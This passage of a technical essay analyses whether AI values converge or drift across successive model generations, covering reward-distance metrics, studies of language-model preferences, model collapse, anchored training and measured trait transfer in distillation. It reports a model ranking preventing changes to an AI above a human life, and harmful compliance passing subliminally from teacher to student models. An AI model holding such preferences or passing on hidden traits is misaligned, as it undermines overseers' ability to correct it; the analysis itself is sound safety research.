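A natural metric can also hide convergence. Daskalakis and colleagues discuss a standard method for finding the main direction in which a matrix stretches space. The method converges from almost any start, but it isn't a contraction under any of the usual distances between vectors, so they had to construct a special metric under which it is. Deviations that grow for a while therefore don't prove that a line of models diverges.

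### Four candidates and the pairs they misjudge

A useful distance for AI values needs a justification that doesn't depend on whether handovers between generations shrink it. At least four measures are obvious candidates, but each gives badly wrong distances for some pairs of models.

- Distance between parameters. If two units inside a neural network trade places along with all their connections, the parameters change but every output stays the same. The two networks are far apart on this measure and have identical values. It also gives no answer for two generations with different numbers of parameters.
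- Distance between output distributions, which compares how probable each response is. A model that gives advice in French is far from one that gives the same advice in English. Two models can also respond identically in every situation tested and want different things in situations that have not come up.
- Distance between reward functions, which give a number to everything that might happen. Multiplying all the numbers by ten changes no choice but creates a large distance. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out the opposite error as well: if all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs reverses every preference while barely moving the function.
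- Distance between answers to value questionnaires. One model is indifferent between two outcomes, while another strongly prefers the first in half of its conversations and the second in the rest. Both choose each outcome 50% of the time on average, so the questionnaire treats them as the same.

Reward functions are the case in which researchers have gone furthest towards a repair.

### Reward distances

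In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action a in a state s, arrives in a state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). It seeks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount γ for every step it lies in the future. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance that ignores two changes to R that never affect which policies are best. The first multiplies R by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, picks any number P(s) for each state and adds γP(s′) − P(s) to the reward. Shaping adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so over a whole path only the starting state's contribution remains, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

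Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first puts each reward function in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any shaping changes this average by exactly the opposite of what it adds to R, so the shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen range of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

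EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a metric because different reward functions can be at distance zero. If the other conditions of Banach's theorem hold, repeated handovers still converge to one class of equivalent reward functions, and it doesn't matter which member of the class a model has.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also removes differences in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes, which don't affect how policies rank if the action's average reward stays the same. It then divides each reward function by its size and measures the distance between the resulting functions. That distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

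Gleave and colleagues give a three-state example that shows why the Euclidean distance between rewards can mislead. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, with intended rewards of (2, 1, 0). One agent has learned the rewards (2, 0, 1), so it wrongly prefers C to B. Another has learned (21, 11, 1), which is ten times the intended rewards plus one. The first agent is only 1.4 from the intended rewards and the second is 21.5 away, though the second makes every choice correctly.

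For a single choice among the three states, standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the length. The intended rewards become (0.71, 0, −0.71), and so do the third agent's, so their distance is 0. The second agent's become (0.71, −0.71, 0), at a distance of 1 on a scale that goes up to 2. While all three states are within reach, the second agent goes to A as intended, and watching it would reveal nothing. The result changes with the states on offer:

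| States within reach | STARC distance | Greatest loss, as a share of the range at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 75% |
| A and B | 0 | 0% |
| B and C | 2 | 100% |

The 75% comes from gambles. The second agent values getting C for certain and a coin toss between A and B at 1 each, so it is indifferent between them. Under the intended rewards, the toss is worth 1.5 and C is worth 0, so choosing C loses 1.5 out of a possible 2.

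Skalse and colleagues proved that this link between distance and loss holds in general. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that its own reward function ranks at least as high. The loss in intended reward is then at most U·d times the difference in intended reward between the best and worst policies, where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. Some such switch also causes a loss of at least L·d times that difference, where L is another constant. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has a weaker upper bound and no lower bound.

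The guarantees apply to one environment at a time. As the table shows, a distance of 0 measured when only A and B are available guarantees nothing once A is no longer available. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could bound the loss from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect. The STARC proofs also assume a single agent and finitely many states and actions.

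EPIC is independent of the environment because it also compares rewards for transitions that cannot occur there. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward function is often inaccurate for such transitions. Including them means relying on preferences that training never determined, but excluding them misses differences that matter when the environment changes. For a line of AI models, including them seems the better risk to take, since each generation is likely to face situations that the previous one did not.

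Measuring distance also adds error. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But when Skalse and colleagues estimated distances by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task, they got 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance is zero, and only 1.71 between the function and its exact opposite. The sampled distances still ranked the reward functions correctly, but a line of models that converged perfectly could appear to stop well short of its target.

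### Whether language models have stable values to compare

Researchers can't directly read a reward function that covers all of a language model's values, so they infer one from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They typically asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, with some random variation around it.

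Larger models fitted this description better. The chance that three preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest. Asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities barely changed when the researchers varied the language, the punctuation, the option labels or the phrasing of the question, or inserted long software logs before it. If this is right, each model is a point in a space with 500 dimensions, and the distance between two models is meaningful. Mazeika and colleagues compared models this way and found that the larger ones were more alike. Some of the values they shared were unwelcome. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

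The order of the options mattered in close calls, where GPT-4o tended to pick the option labeled "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labeled "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders made the utilities more accurate. Their interpretation is plausible, but the average cannot distinguish an indifferent model from one with a weak preference and a strong tendency to pick a particular label.

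Changing the task had a much larger effect than changing the wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with 50 of the outcomes and five newer or widely used models. They asked each question plainly and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme contexts and 1.55 between a typical pair of contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death when the death was in any of six of the seven world regions. It did so for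 two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

A clinical study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), found more stability. It reworded the ethically important phrases in medical cases, from lightly to almost completely, and gave the cases to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rewording reversed fewer than 9% of decisions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the study repeated the question unchanged. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because rewording a case doesn't change the model's task.

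Another test concerns how preferences respond to amounts. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this standard. But when the same models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

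The test is strict, since one small dip fails a sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. The results still cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply grows with model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. With reasoning, their pass rates rose to 59% and 74%, but GLM-4.5's fell from 80% to 71%.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single model may hold several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Random variation around one ranking can produce occasional cycles like this, but not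 as strong as those in the data. The number of rankings that best explained the choices ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Two models can therefore agree on average but disagree in most individual conversations, and a questionnaire would give a misleading measure of the distance between them.

However, some of the inconsistency in the moral choices may come from patchy knowledge rather than competing values. It also took almost five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American city has more people, even though that question has one correct order.

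It is also unclear how much these preferences guide behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which models competed to produce the best work, and a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if they won. The estimated utilities predicted held-out choices with over 85% accuracy for every model and subject area, but promising a preferred outcome did not work as an incentive. A distance between stated preferences may therefore miss much of what overseers care about. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found serious limitations in surveys of models' cultural values, including that the answers may reflect the design of the survey rather than the model.

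The studies support coarse distances better than fine ones. Current models reliably prefer saving a life to receiving money, and a successor that reversed this preference would stand out. Exchange rates between similar goods are much less stable. One remedy is to describe a model's values separately in each context, so that 50 outcomes in five contexts give 250 numbers, and to define the distance between two models as the largest difference in any context. This is a proper metric on those descriptions, but it covers only the contexts tested.

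Small measurement errors can spoil an estimate of k. Hardt's method gave k = 0.5 for three generations with deviations of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the developer measures the middle model in a slightly different context and gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, the estimate rises to 1.0, which means no contraction. If the measurement is 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.2. The same caution applies to the drift scores that some self-improvement loops rely on.

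### When a small distance allows a large loss

Even a perfectly measured deviation in values might predict outcomes poorly. According to the fragility objection, a powerful optimiser can turn a tiny difference in values into a disaster by steering towards the situations where the difference matters.

Suppose that people value a project at its benefit minus its harm, while an AI values it at its benefit minus 0.99 times its harm, so the weights on harm differ by only 0.01. On ordinary projects, where the benefit is perhaps twice the harm or half of it, the AI and the people always agree about what is worth doing. A more capable AI searches more widely and finds a project with a benefit of 995 and a harm of 1,000. The AI values this project at 5 and goes ahead if it has no better option. People value the same project at −5, and would value a version a thousand times as large at −5,000.

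The objection is correct about distances between weights but fails for a distance based on consequences. Let D be the largest disagreement between the AI's values and the intended ones about anything the AI could bring about. Relative to the intended values, the AI can overvalue the option it chooses by at most D and undervalue the best option by at most D, so it loses at most 2D compared with the best option, however hard it optimises. In this example D is 0.01 times the greatest harm within reach, so if that harm is 1,000, D is 10 and the loss cannot exceed 20.

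STARC also passes this test. If the AI can only choose how far to scale up the bad project, its values and the intended ones rank the choices in opposite orders, and the STARC distance is 2, the maximum. But STARC bounds the loss only as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. When that range extends from a flourishing world to a ruined one, losing 1% of it may still be far too much.

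These distances require much more knowledge than a comparison of weights does. To calculate D, someone must know how the AI would value every outcome it could cause, including outcomes that nobody has imagined. EPIC's upper bound has the same problem because it contains a factor K, which is large when an agent often visits transitions that the comparison rarely sampled. With uniform sampling, K can be as high as 4,096 in an environment with only 32 states and four actions, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. If the AI's values omit something that the AI can make arbitrarily bad, D has no upper limit. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising an incomplete measure of what people want can sometimes do arbitrarily great harm.

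A distance that depends on consequences also changes as AI becomes more capable. If a successor copies the weights exactly but can cause ten times as much harm, D rises from 10 to 100, although the values are the same. Suppose each handover halves the error in the weights but triples the greatest harm the model can cause. The weights converge to the intended ones, yet D grows by half with every generation. To make D shrink, each handover would have to cut the error in the weights to less than a third of its previous size, or the developers would have to restrict what the new model can do.

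## Training on a model's own judgement or on an outside reference

Whatever distance a developer chooses, k depends on where the successor's training signal comes from. The signal can come entirely from the current model, or partly from something that stays the same when the model changes. Even a small contribution from such an outside source can determine whether a line of models settles.

### Self-referential and anchored maps

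A map is self-referential when the successor learns only from what the current model writes or approves. If copying is perfect, k = 1 and every set of values reproduces itself. A model that deceives its users would write and approve deceptive answers, and its successor would learn to deceive just as much. The map does not depend on the intended values v, so nothing in it moves later generations towards them.

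An anchored map brings in a reference from outside the line of models, such as human data or human judgement, at every handover. Let w be the anchor's weight, the share of the training signal that comes from the reference, and let a be the reference's own deviation from v. Let s be the inherited slope, the factor by which a handover would multiply a deviation if there were no anchor. Then

x(n+1) = (1 − w)·s·x(n) + w·a

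The contraction factor is (1 − w)s. If s = 1, any positive w makes it less than 1. If s = 1.1, w must exceed 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. The fixed point is x* = w·a/(1 − (1 − w)s). For s = 1 this equals a whatever the weight, so the line ends up with exactly the anchor's errors. For s above 1 it lies further from the intended values than the anchor does. With s = 1.1 and a = 0.2:

| Anchor weight w | Factor (1 − w)s | Stable fixed point |
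|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.045 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

An anchor just above the threshold stops the runaway growth but leaves the line of models ten times as far from the intended values as the anchor is.

### Models trained only on their own output

Real copying is never perfect, because a successor sees only a finite sample of its predecessor's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution (its rare cases) disappear. They called this model collapse and showed that it can occur in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

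Repeatedly refitting a bell curve to its own samples shows the mechanism. Each round draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proved that the expected width shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor per round. Larger samples slow this collapse but don't prevent it. For n = 10 the factor is about 0.973, which leaves 6% of the original width after 100 rounds. For n = 100 it is 0.9975, which leaves 78%.

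Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reproduced the effect with an image model. The first model learned thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and each later copy trained only on images generated by the previous copy. Within fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had become one blurred shape. When Gilestro added about 10% real digits at each generation, all thirty survived. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed mathematically that the long-run behaviour is qualitatively different when an outside source contributes samples, even if its contribution is small.

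Rare cases matter for values as well. A model's refusal to help with an unusual kind of fraud may depend on a handful of examples, and a finite sample of its output can easily contain no such examples.

### A theorem about mixed training data

Bertrand and colleagues gave the first stability proof for mixed data. They kept all n real examples at every handover and added λn examples generated by the current model, so the anchor (the real data) has weight 1/(1 + λ). The parameters θ* are those that fit the real data best among all that the model's design allows. With unlimited samples, θ* is a fixed point for every λ, because it is the best fit both to the real data and to the output of a model with those parameters.

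Whether θ* is also stable depends on three more quantities. Here ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from θ*, and L limits how much that sharpness varies from one data point to another. Bertrand and colleagues proved that θ* is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

A network has many parameters, so describing a handover takes a table of slopes, the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small deviation in each direction. By the theorem, one handover multiplies a small deviation in any direction by at most q/(1 − q), where q is the left-hand side of the condition. This bound is below 1 exactly when q is below 1/2. With λ = 0.4 and Lε/α = 0.1, q is 0.44 and the bound is 0.79.

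The guarantee covers only starting points near θ*, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition limits synthetic data to a third of the total even for a perfect model design (ε = 0). Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, removed that limit. For ε = 0, their factor is λ/(1 + λ), which is the synthetic share, as in the anchored map with s = 1. For Lε/α = 0.1, their result allows up to five synthetic examples for every real one.

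Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly retrained image generators on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small pictures, and FFHQ-64, a dataset of 70,000 faces. Every model that trained only on its own output deteriorated. When all the real data was included, a diffusion model called EDM remained stable on CIFAR-10 for every λ they tried, up to 1, but on FFHQ-64 only for λ below about 0.5. At λ = 1, a statistical measure of the generated faces' distance from real ones could keep growing, but a developer judging by eye would have missed this because the faces still looked about as good as those from a model retrained on real data alone.

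Although the theorem is about data, it has an uncomfortable implication for values, because the fixed point θ* is the best imitation of the real data, including anything in them that people would rather not pass on.

### Whether the share or the number of real examples matters

Gilestro's mathematical model seems to contradict all this. It treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency. Every generation trains on n samples of its parent's output and m real samples, and copies the frequencies it finds there. Diversity is the probability that two random samples are different items. It settles at

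m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

times the diversity of the real data. When m is much smaller than n, this is close to 2m/(2m + 1), and n drops out. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the model adds them to 200 generated samples or to two million. Biologists know the same rule from conservation, where one migrant per generation is the usual advice for small, isolated populations.

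By contrast, the formulas of Bertrand and Ferbach depend on the ratio λ. The results are compatible because Gilestro's model includes random losses, while the stability theorem measures only the pull of the real samples. Gilestro's model has the same contraction factor as Ferbach's formula, n/(n + m). Doubling n roughly halves the pull of the real samples, but it also halves the random losses that the pull has to offset, so the balance between them depends only on m.

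For values, the pull is often the more important of the two. With ten real samples among two million, the contraction factor is 0.999995, and halving a deviation takes about 140,000 handovers. A pull this weak is enough to counter random losses, which are just as slow, but not a steady push. Suppose training on the model's own output makes a bad habit more common by 0.1 percentage points per handover. If the developer adds ten real samples to 200 generated ones, the pull balances the push once the habit is about 2 points too common. If the developer adds ten real samples to two million generated ones, the pull can never exceed 0.0005 points per handover, and the habit spreads until it is universal.

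Gilestro's results with trained networks are consistent with this. The digit model exaggerates whatever is already common, and it needed about 10% real data where the formula gave 5%. In another network, the distance from the truth fell as the share of real data increased, throughout the range Gilestro tested.

Preserving rare items also takes many real samples. A batch of m real samples contains an item of frequency p with probability 1 − e^(−mp). If a behaviour appears in one example out of 10,000, a developer needs about 10,000 real examples per generation for a 63% chance of including it. The examples must also cover the right subject. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, real data about a single topic preserved about half of its rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten topics preserved 7%.

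Developers may not know which of their data are real. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a bell curve fitted to an ever-growing pool of unlabelled real and generated samples. The fit converges to the truth if and only if the real share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's share of the pool, sums to infinity over all batches. With batches of equal size, batch t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool when it is added, so a constant real share of 1% is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the real share also falls as 1/t, the sum is finite and some error is permanent. This convergence condition resembles Hardt's condition on fresh text.

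Convergence can still be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer proved that synthetic data do not reduce the rate of convergence of the estimated mean as long as they make up less than half of each batch. Above that share, convergence can become arbitrarily slow.

Keeping old data limits drift across generations even if no new real data arrive, but it does not reverse the drift. In the same model, the expected squared error of the mean then never exceeds twice its initial value, because the first real batch stays in the pool. In the experiments in *Collapse or Thrive*, models also remained stable when generated data accumulated alongside the real data, even though the real share approached zero. They collapsed when generated data replaced the real data, and their performance declined slowly when each model trained on only a fixed-size part of the pool.

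### When the reference moves

Human judgements change over time, for good and bad reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extended performative prediction to cover this. A share w of the data comes from an outside source that may change but does not respond to the model, and the rest responds as before. The contraction factor becomes

(1 − w)·εβ/γ

where ε is once again the sensitivity of the data to the model. The old factor εβ/γ takes the place of the inherited slope s, so retraining that would diverge at 1.1 converges once w exceeds 0.09.

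When the outside source changes, so does the stable model. If w stays constant and β = γ, the stable model moves by at most w/(1 − (1 − w)s) times the change in the source. The same factor determines how much of an anchor's error reaches the stable model. For s = 1.1, the factor is 10 when w = 0.1 and 1.7 when w = 0.2, so a weak anchor can magnify every change in the source. Changing w also moves the stable model, and the effect can be larger if the outside data are very different from the data that the model brings about.

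A line of models also trails behind a reference that keeps moving. If s = 1 and the reference moves by 0.1 per handover in one direction, the models eventually trail it by 0.1/w, or 0.5 for w = 0.2. Giving the reference more weight (a larger w) reduces this gap, which is good if people are learning what they really want but bad if their judgement is getting worse.

Lee and Zrnic tested their theory on credit records for 30,000 people. In their simulation, some people changed what they could about themselves to get a better score, while an outside group ignored the model. They measured regret, the total extra loss compared with each round's stable model. A model with low regret is nearly stable but not necessarily good. When the outside group stayed the same, giving it more weight for longer reduced regret. When the group changed at random every round, reducing its weight faster lowered regret.

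### Selection among a model's own outputs

People usually train a successor only on the outputs they like from its predecessor. For example, some image generators show four pictures and let the user enlarge one, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach and colleagues modelled this as a choice among K outputs, where the chance of picking an output with reward r is proportional to e^r. They proved that if each successor trains only on the chosen outputs, the average reward rises to the maximum and variation in reward vanishes. The outputs that share the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another.

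Even a mild preference among users can make nearly all of a model's answers flattering after enough handovers. Suppose that users favour flattering answers over frank ones by a factor of 1.1, and that half of the answers are flattering at the start. If users choose from a very large number of options, the odds of flattery rise by 10% per handover. After 10 handovers 72% of answers are flattering, and after 100 handovers 99.99% are. The users may have wanted only a little more flattery, but a choice between two answers shows only which one is better, not how much of each kind people want overall. Human selection therefore has its own fixed point, which may be far from what people intended.

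Mixing in reference data limits the damage. If 10% of the training data in this example always come from the original half-and-half mix, flattery settles at 68%. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the original mix is no longer a fixed point, because selection moves the model away from it at every handover.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allowed for users who disagree and choose inconsistently. They proved that the map is a contraction if w exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is a half when users choose between two outputs and three quarters when they choose among four. The threshold makes sense because selection among K outputs can make any one of them at most K times as common, and an anchored map with s = K contracts if (1 − w)K < 1. This threshold covers the worst case, and the flattery example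 settles with a much smaller anchor.

Zhao and colleagues found that, without reference data, the process converges but is unstable under small changes in the rewards. For example, if users liked flattery and frankness equally, any mix of the two would persist, but even the slightest preference for one would eventually eliminate the other.

### Two curators with different preferences

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, extended Ferbach's model from one set of preferences to two. The Owner, a company, selects the outputs that its next model will learn from. The Public then selects among the new model's outputs by sharing and upvoting them, and its choices join the pool of data for later rounds. The long-run result depends on which outputs each of them likes best:

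- If they have the same favourites, everything else disappears at an exponential rate.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If there is no overlap, the Owner's favourites survive, and the Public decides only which of those remain.

Suppose the Owner likes A and B equally, while the Public likes C best, then B, then A. The models end up producing only B. If the Owner liked A slightly more than B, the models would end up producing only A, and the Public would have no influence.

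The Owner's dominance depends on which outputs each new model learns from. Falahati and colleagues assume that each new model exactly reproduces the Owner's selection. If new models learned only from outputs that had passed both selections, each made from a very large pool, the two rewards would add up, so the order of the selections would not matter. The outputs with the highest combined reward would win, and that could well be C. A company that wants users' preferences to count should therefore check where users' choices enter the loop.

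Falahati and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem. When the two curators' favourites differ, no process of this kind can have all of these properties:

- Full coverage: some outputs that only the Owner likes best survive, and so do some that only the Public likes best.
- Equal influence: exchanging the two curators' preferences leaves the result unchanged.
- Independence from the starting point: any first model that can produce every output leads to the same result.

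They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. But full coverage fails in all three long-run results, which suggests that giving up equal influence or independence would not restore it.

The theory assumes that the original data shrink to a negligible share of the pool. If instead a fixed share w of every training set came from an outside reference, this anchor would keep each output at or above w times its frequency in that reference. With w = 0.1, a moral view that makes up 20% of the reference would never fall below 2% of the model's output.

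Falahati and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2, an early language model, using sentence length in place of values. The Owner selected 1,000 of 10,000 sentences, and the model trained on them. The model then wrote 2,000 more sentences, and the Public selected 1,000 of those. When both preferred four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferences did not overlap, the average settled at around four. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range in that second test as 1–3 words in one place and 3–4 in another, and only 3–4 fits the theorem. Preferences about length are much simpler than values. They also stayed fixed in these tests, whereas real users' preferences may change as they use the models.

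### What could serve as an anchor for values

The outside reference is less obvious for values than for a picture of a face. Candidates include an archive of past human judgements, live oversight by people, and a constitution that the model reads. Each can lose its independence when AI helps to write or interpret it.

The anchored map shows how much independence an anchor can lose before it stops working. Suppose the reference picks up a fraction c of the current model's deviation, so that its own deviation becomes a + c·x(n). The contraction factor then rises from (1 − w)s to (1 − w)s + w·c. With s = 1.1, w = 0.2 and a = 0.2 as before, the fixed point moves from 0.33 at c = 0 to 0.67 at c = 0.3 and 2.0 at c = 0.5. At c = 0.6 the factor reaches 1 and there is no fixed point, although a fifth of the training signal still nominally comes from outside. Comparing the model with the reference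 is a poor test for this problem because it misses the deviation they share.

An archive of human judgements is the easiest anchor to keep independent, because nobody can influence answers that people gave ten years ago, provided that the original records survive. However, later models will face questions that those people were never asked, and Gilestro's result on topics suggests that judgements about other matters would give little protection. A model trained on the archive could answer the new questions, but if it supplies nine out of ten answers, the archive is mostly machine judgement, and the model's errors on new questions may be the ones that the archive should correct. Replacing the original archive with model output is even worse, since in Gilestro's simulations a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its reference never recovered what it had lost, even when it later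 received real data.

Live oversight can cover new questions and follow people as they revise their views. It is a moving reference in Lee and Zrnic's terms only while people's judgements do not respond to the model. Once they do, those judgements join the data that the model influences, and w shrinks. This can happen when a busy reviewer reads an AI's summary of a long piece of work instead of the work itself. It can also happen through the wider culture. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a loop in which people select machine-written text, and the text they keep enters a community's language and later becomes training data. The social part of that loop can have effects even if nobody retrains a model. Distorted overseers would be a problem without any AI, but here the distortion would also grow with the model's deviation.

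Gilestro simulated 60 agents over 80 generations and scored them only on how well they agreed with one another. They converged on a confident consensus that was wrong. Gilestro notes that this was bound to happen, since a rule that rewards agreement produces agreement. The same objection applies to a panel of models from the same line, because their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. Companies may be tempted to use such a panel in place of scarce reviewers.

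A constitution has the advantage of fixed wording that people can read. But training depends on how that wording is interpreted, and at Anthropic, Claude ranks possible responses by the constitution. Suppose the document forbids "serious harm" and one generation reads this slightly too narrowly. It approves some responses that the drafters would have rejected, and its successor learns the narrower reading and uses it in training the next generation. The text has not changed, but on this point the map is as self-referential as self-rewarding training, in which a model scores its own answers. For clear instructions, such as to stop when told to, c is probably close to 0. For vague terms it could be close to 1, and such terms are hard to avoid in a document that must cover unforeseen situations.

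Earlier Claude models also gave input on the drafting. This may do no harm, and may even reduce a, if people weigh each suggestion and reject the bad ones. The risk is greater if each generation revises the text that will govern the next, because the written statement of the intended values would then drift with the models. One safeguard is to keep the drafters' rulings on hard cases alongside the text and have people decide new cases at every handover without seeing the model's answers. Comparing the model's answers with these rulings would show whether its reading of the text had changed, but this would require human reviewers again.

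## Measurements of what one model passes to the next

The strength of the anchor a line of models needs depends on the inherited slope s. Researchers have begun to measure such slopes, though they mostly don't call them slopes.

### Estimating the slope of one handover

The method is to make two versions of a teacher that differ in one value, train a student on each version's output in exactly the same way, and give all four models the same test. If the teachers score x₁ and x₂ and their students score y₁ and y₂, then

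s = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂)

The handover error δ shifts both students equally, so it cancels. The intended values v also cancel, so an experimenter can measure a slope without knowing the right values. For the same reason, the slope gives no information about where the line of models will settle.

The two teachers' scores must be far enough apart to measure the slope precisely. On a test of 100 questions, each student's score has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the difference between two students' scores has a standard error of up to about 7 points. This makes the slope uncertain by about 0.7 if the teachers are 10 points apart, but by only 0.14 if they are 50 points apart. However, a wide gap gives only the average slope between two distant points. For example, the rule x/2 + x³/2 has an average slope of 0.9 between 0 and 0.9, but its slope at 0.9 is 1.7.

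Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came close to this design. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of a business goal, and another copy to avoid them. In a test of such dilemmas, the first avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the second 56.3%, a gap of 31.4 points. Both then answered the same science and general knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only those that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. Students trained on these answers ended up 27.7 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 points apart for Granite-4.1-8B. Dividing these gaps by the teachers' gap gives slopes of 0.88 and 0.75.

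Those gaps are the largest among six teacher-student pairings. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the Granite students barely differed. Slopes also fell when the teacher only scored text the student had written, which is the other main way one generation trains the next.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) calculated a slope directly in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* and called it a transfer ratio. Their teachers complied with harmful requests to varying degrees. Each student started from the same base model as its teacher and trained only on answers to harmless prompts. The table gives the results for the most compliant teachers alongside Tang and Yen's results.

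| Handover | Teachers' gap (points) | Students' gap (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yen, Qwen student, teacher writes | 31.4 | 27.7 | 0.88 |
| Tang and Yen, Granite student, teacher writes | 31.4 | 23.5 | 0.75 |
| Tang and Yen, Qwen student, teacher scores | 31.4 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| Tang and Yen, Granite student, teacher scores | 31.4 | 9.1 | 0.29 |
| König and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 88 | 54 | 0.61 |
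| König and colleagues, Llama-2 | 96 | 31 | 0.32 |

Every slope in the table is below 1, but these are averages over wide gaps, so they are weaker evidence of contraction than they seem. Tang and Yen also trained students on answers from the unmodified teacher, which avoided harm 50.6% of the time. That teacher and the harm-avoiding one differed by only 5.7 points, but their Qwen students differed by 13.2 points and their Granite students by 6.9, which gives slopes of 2.3 and 1.2. The gap between the teachers is small enough for noise to matter, and the harm-avoiding teacher may have changed more than its score shows. Still, these results don't show that the handover contracts everywhere.

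Whether values appear to amplify or contract can also depend on the scale. König and colleagues' two most compliant Qwen teachers had compliance rates of 83% and 92%, and their students had rates of 41% and 60%. The slope is 2.1 in percentage points, which suggests amplification, but 0.9 in log-odds, the scale Du and colleagues used for their K, which suggests slight contraction. The slopes differ because a percentage near 100 has little room left to rise.

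### Traits that travel through unrelated data

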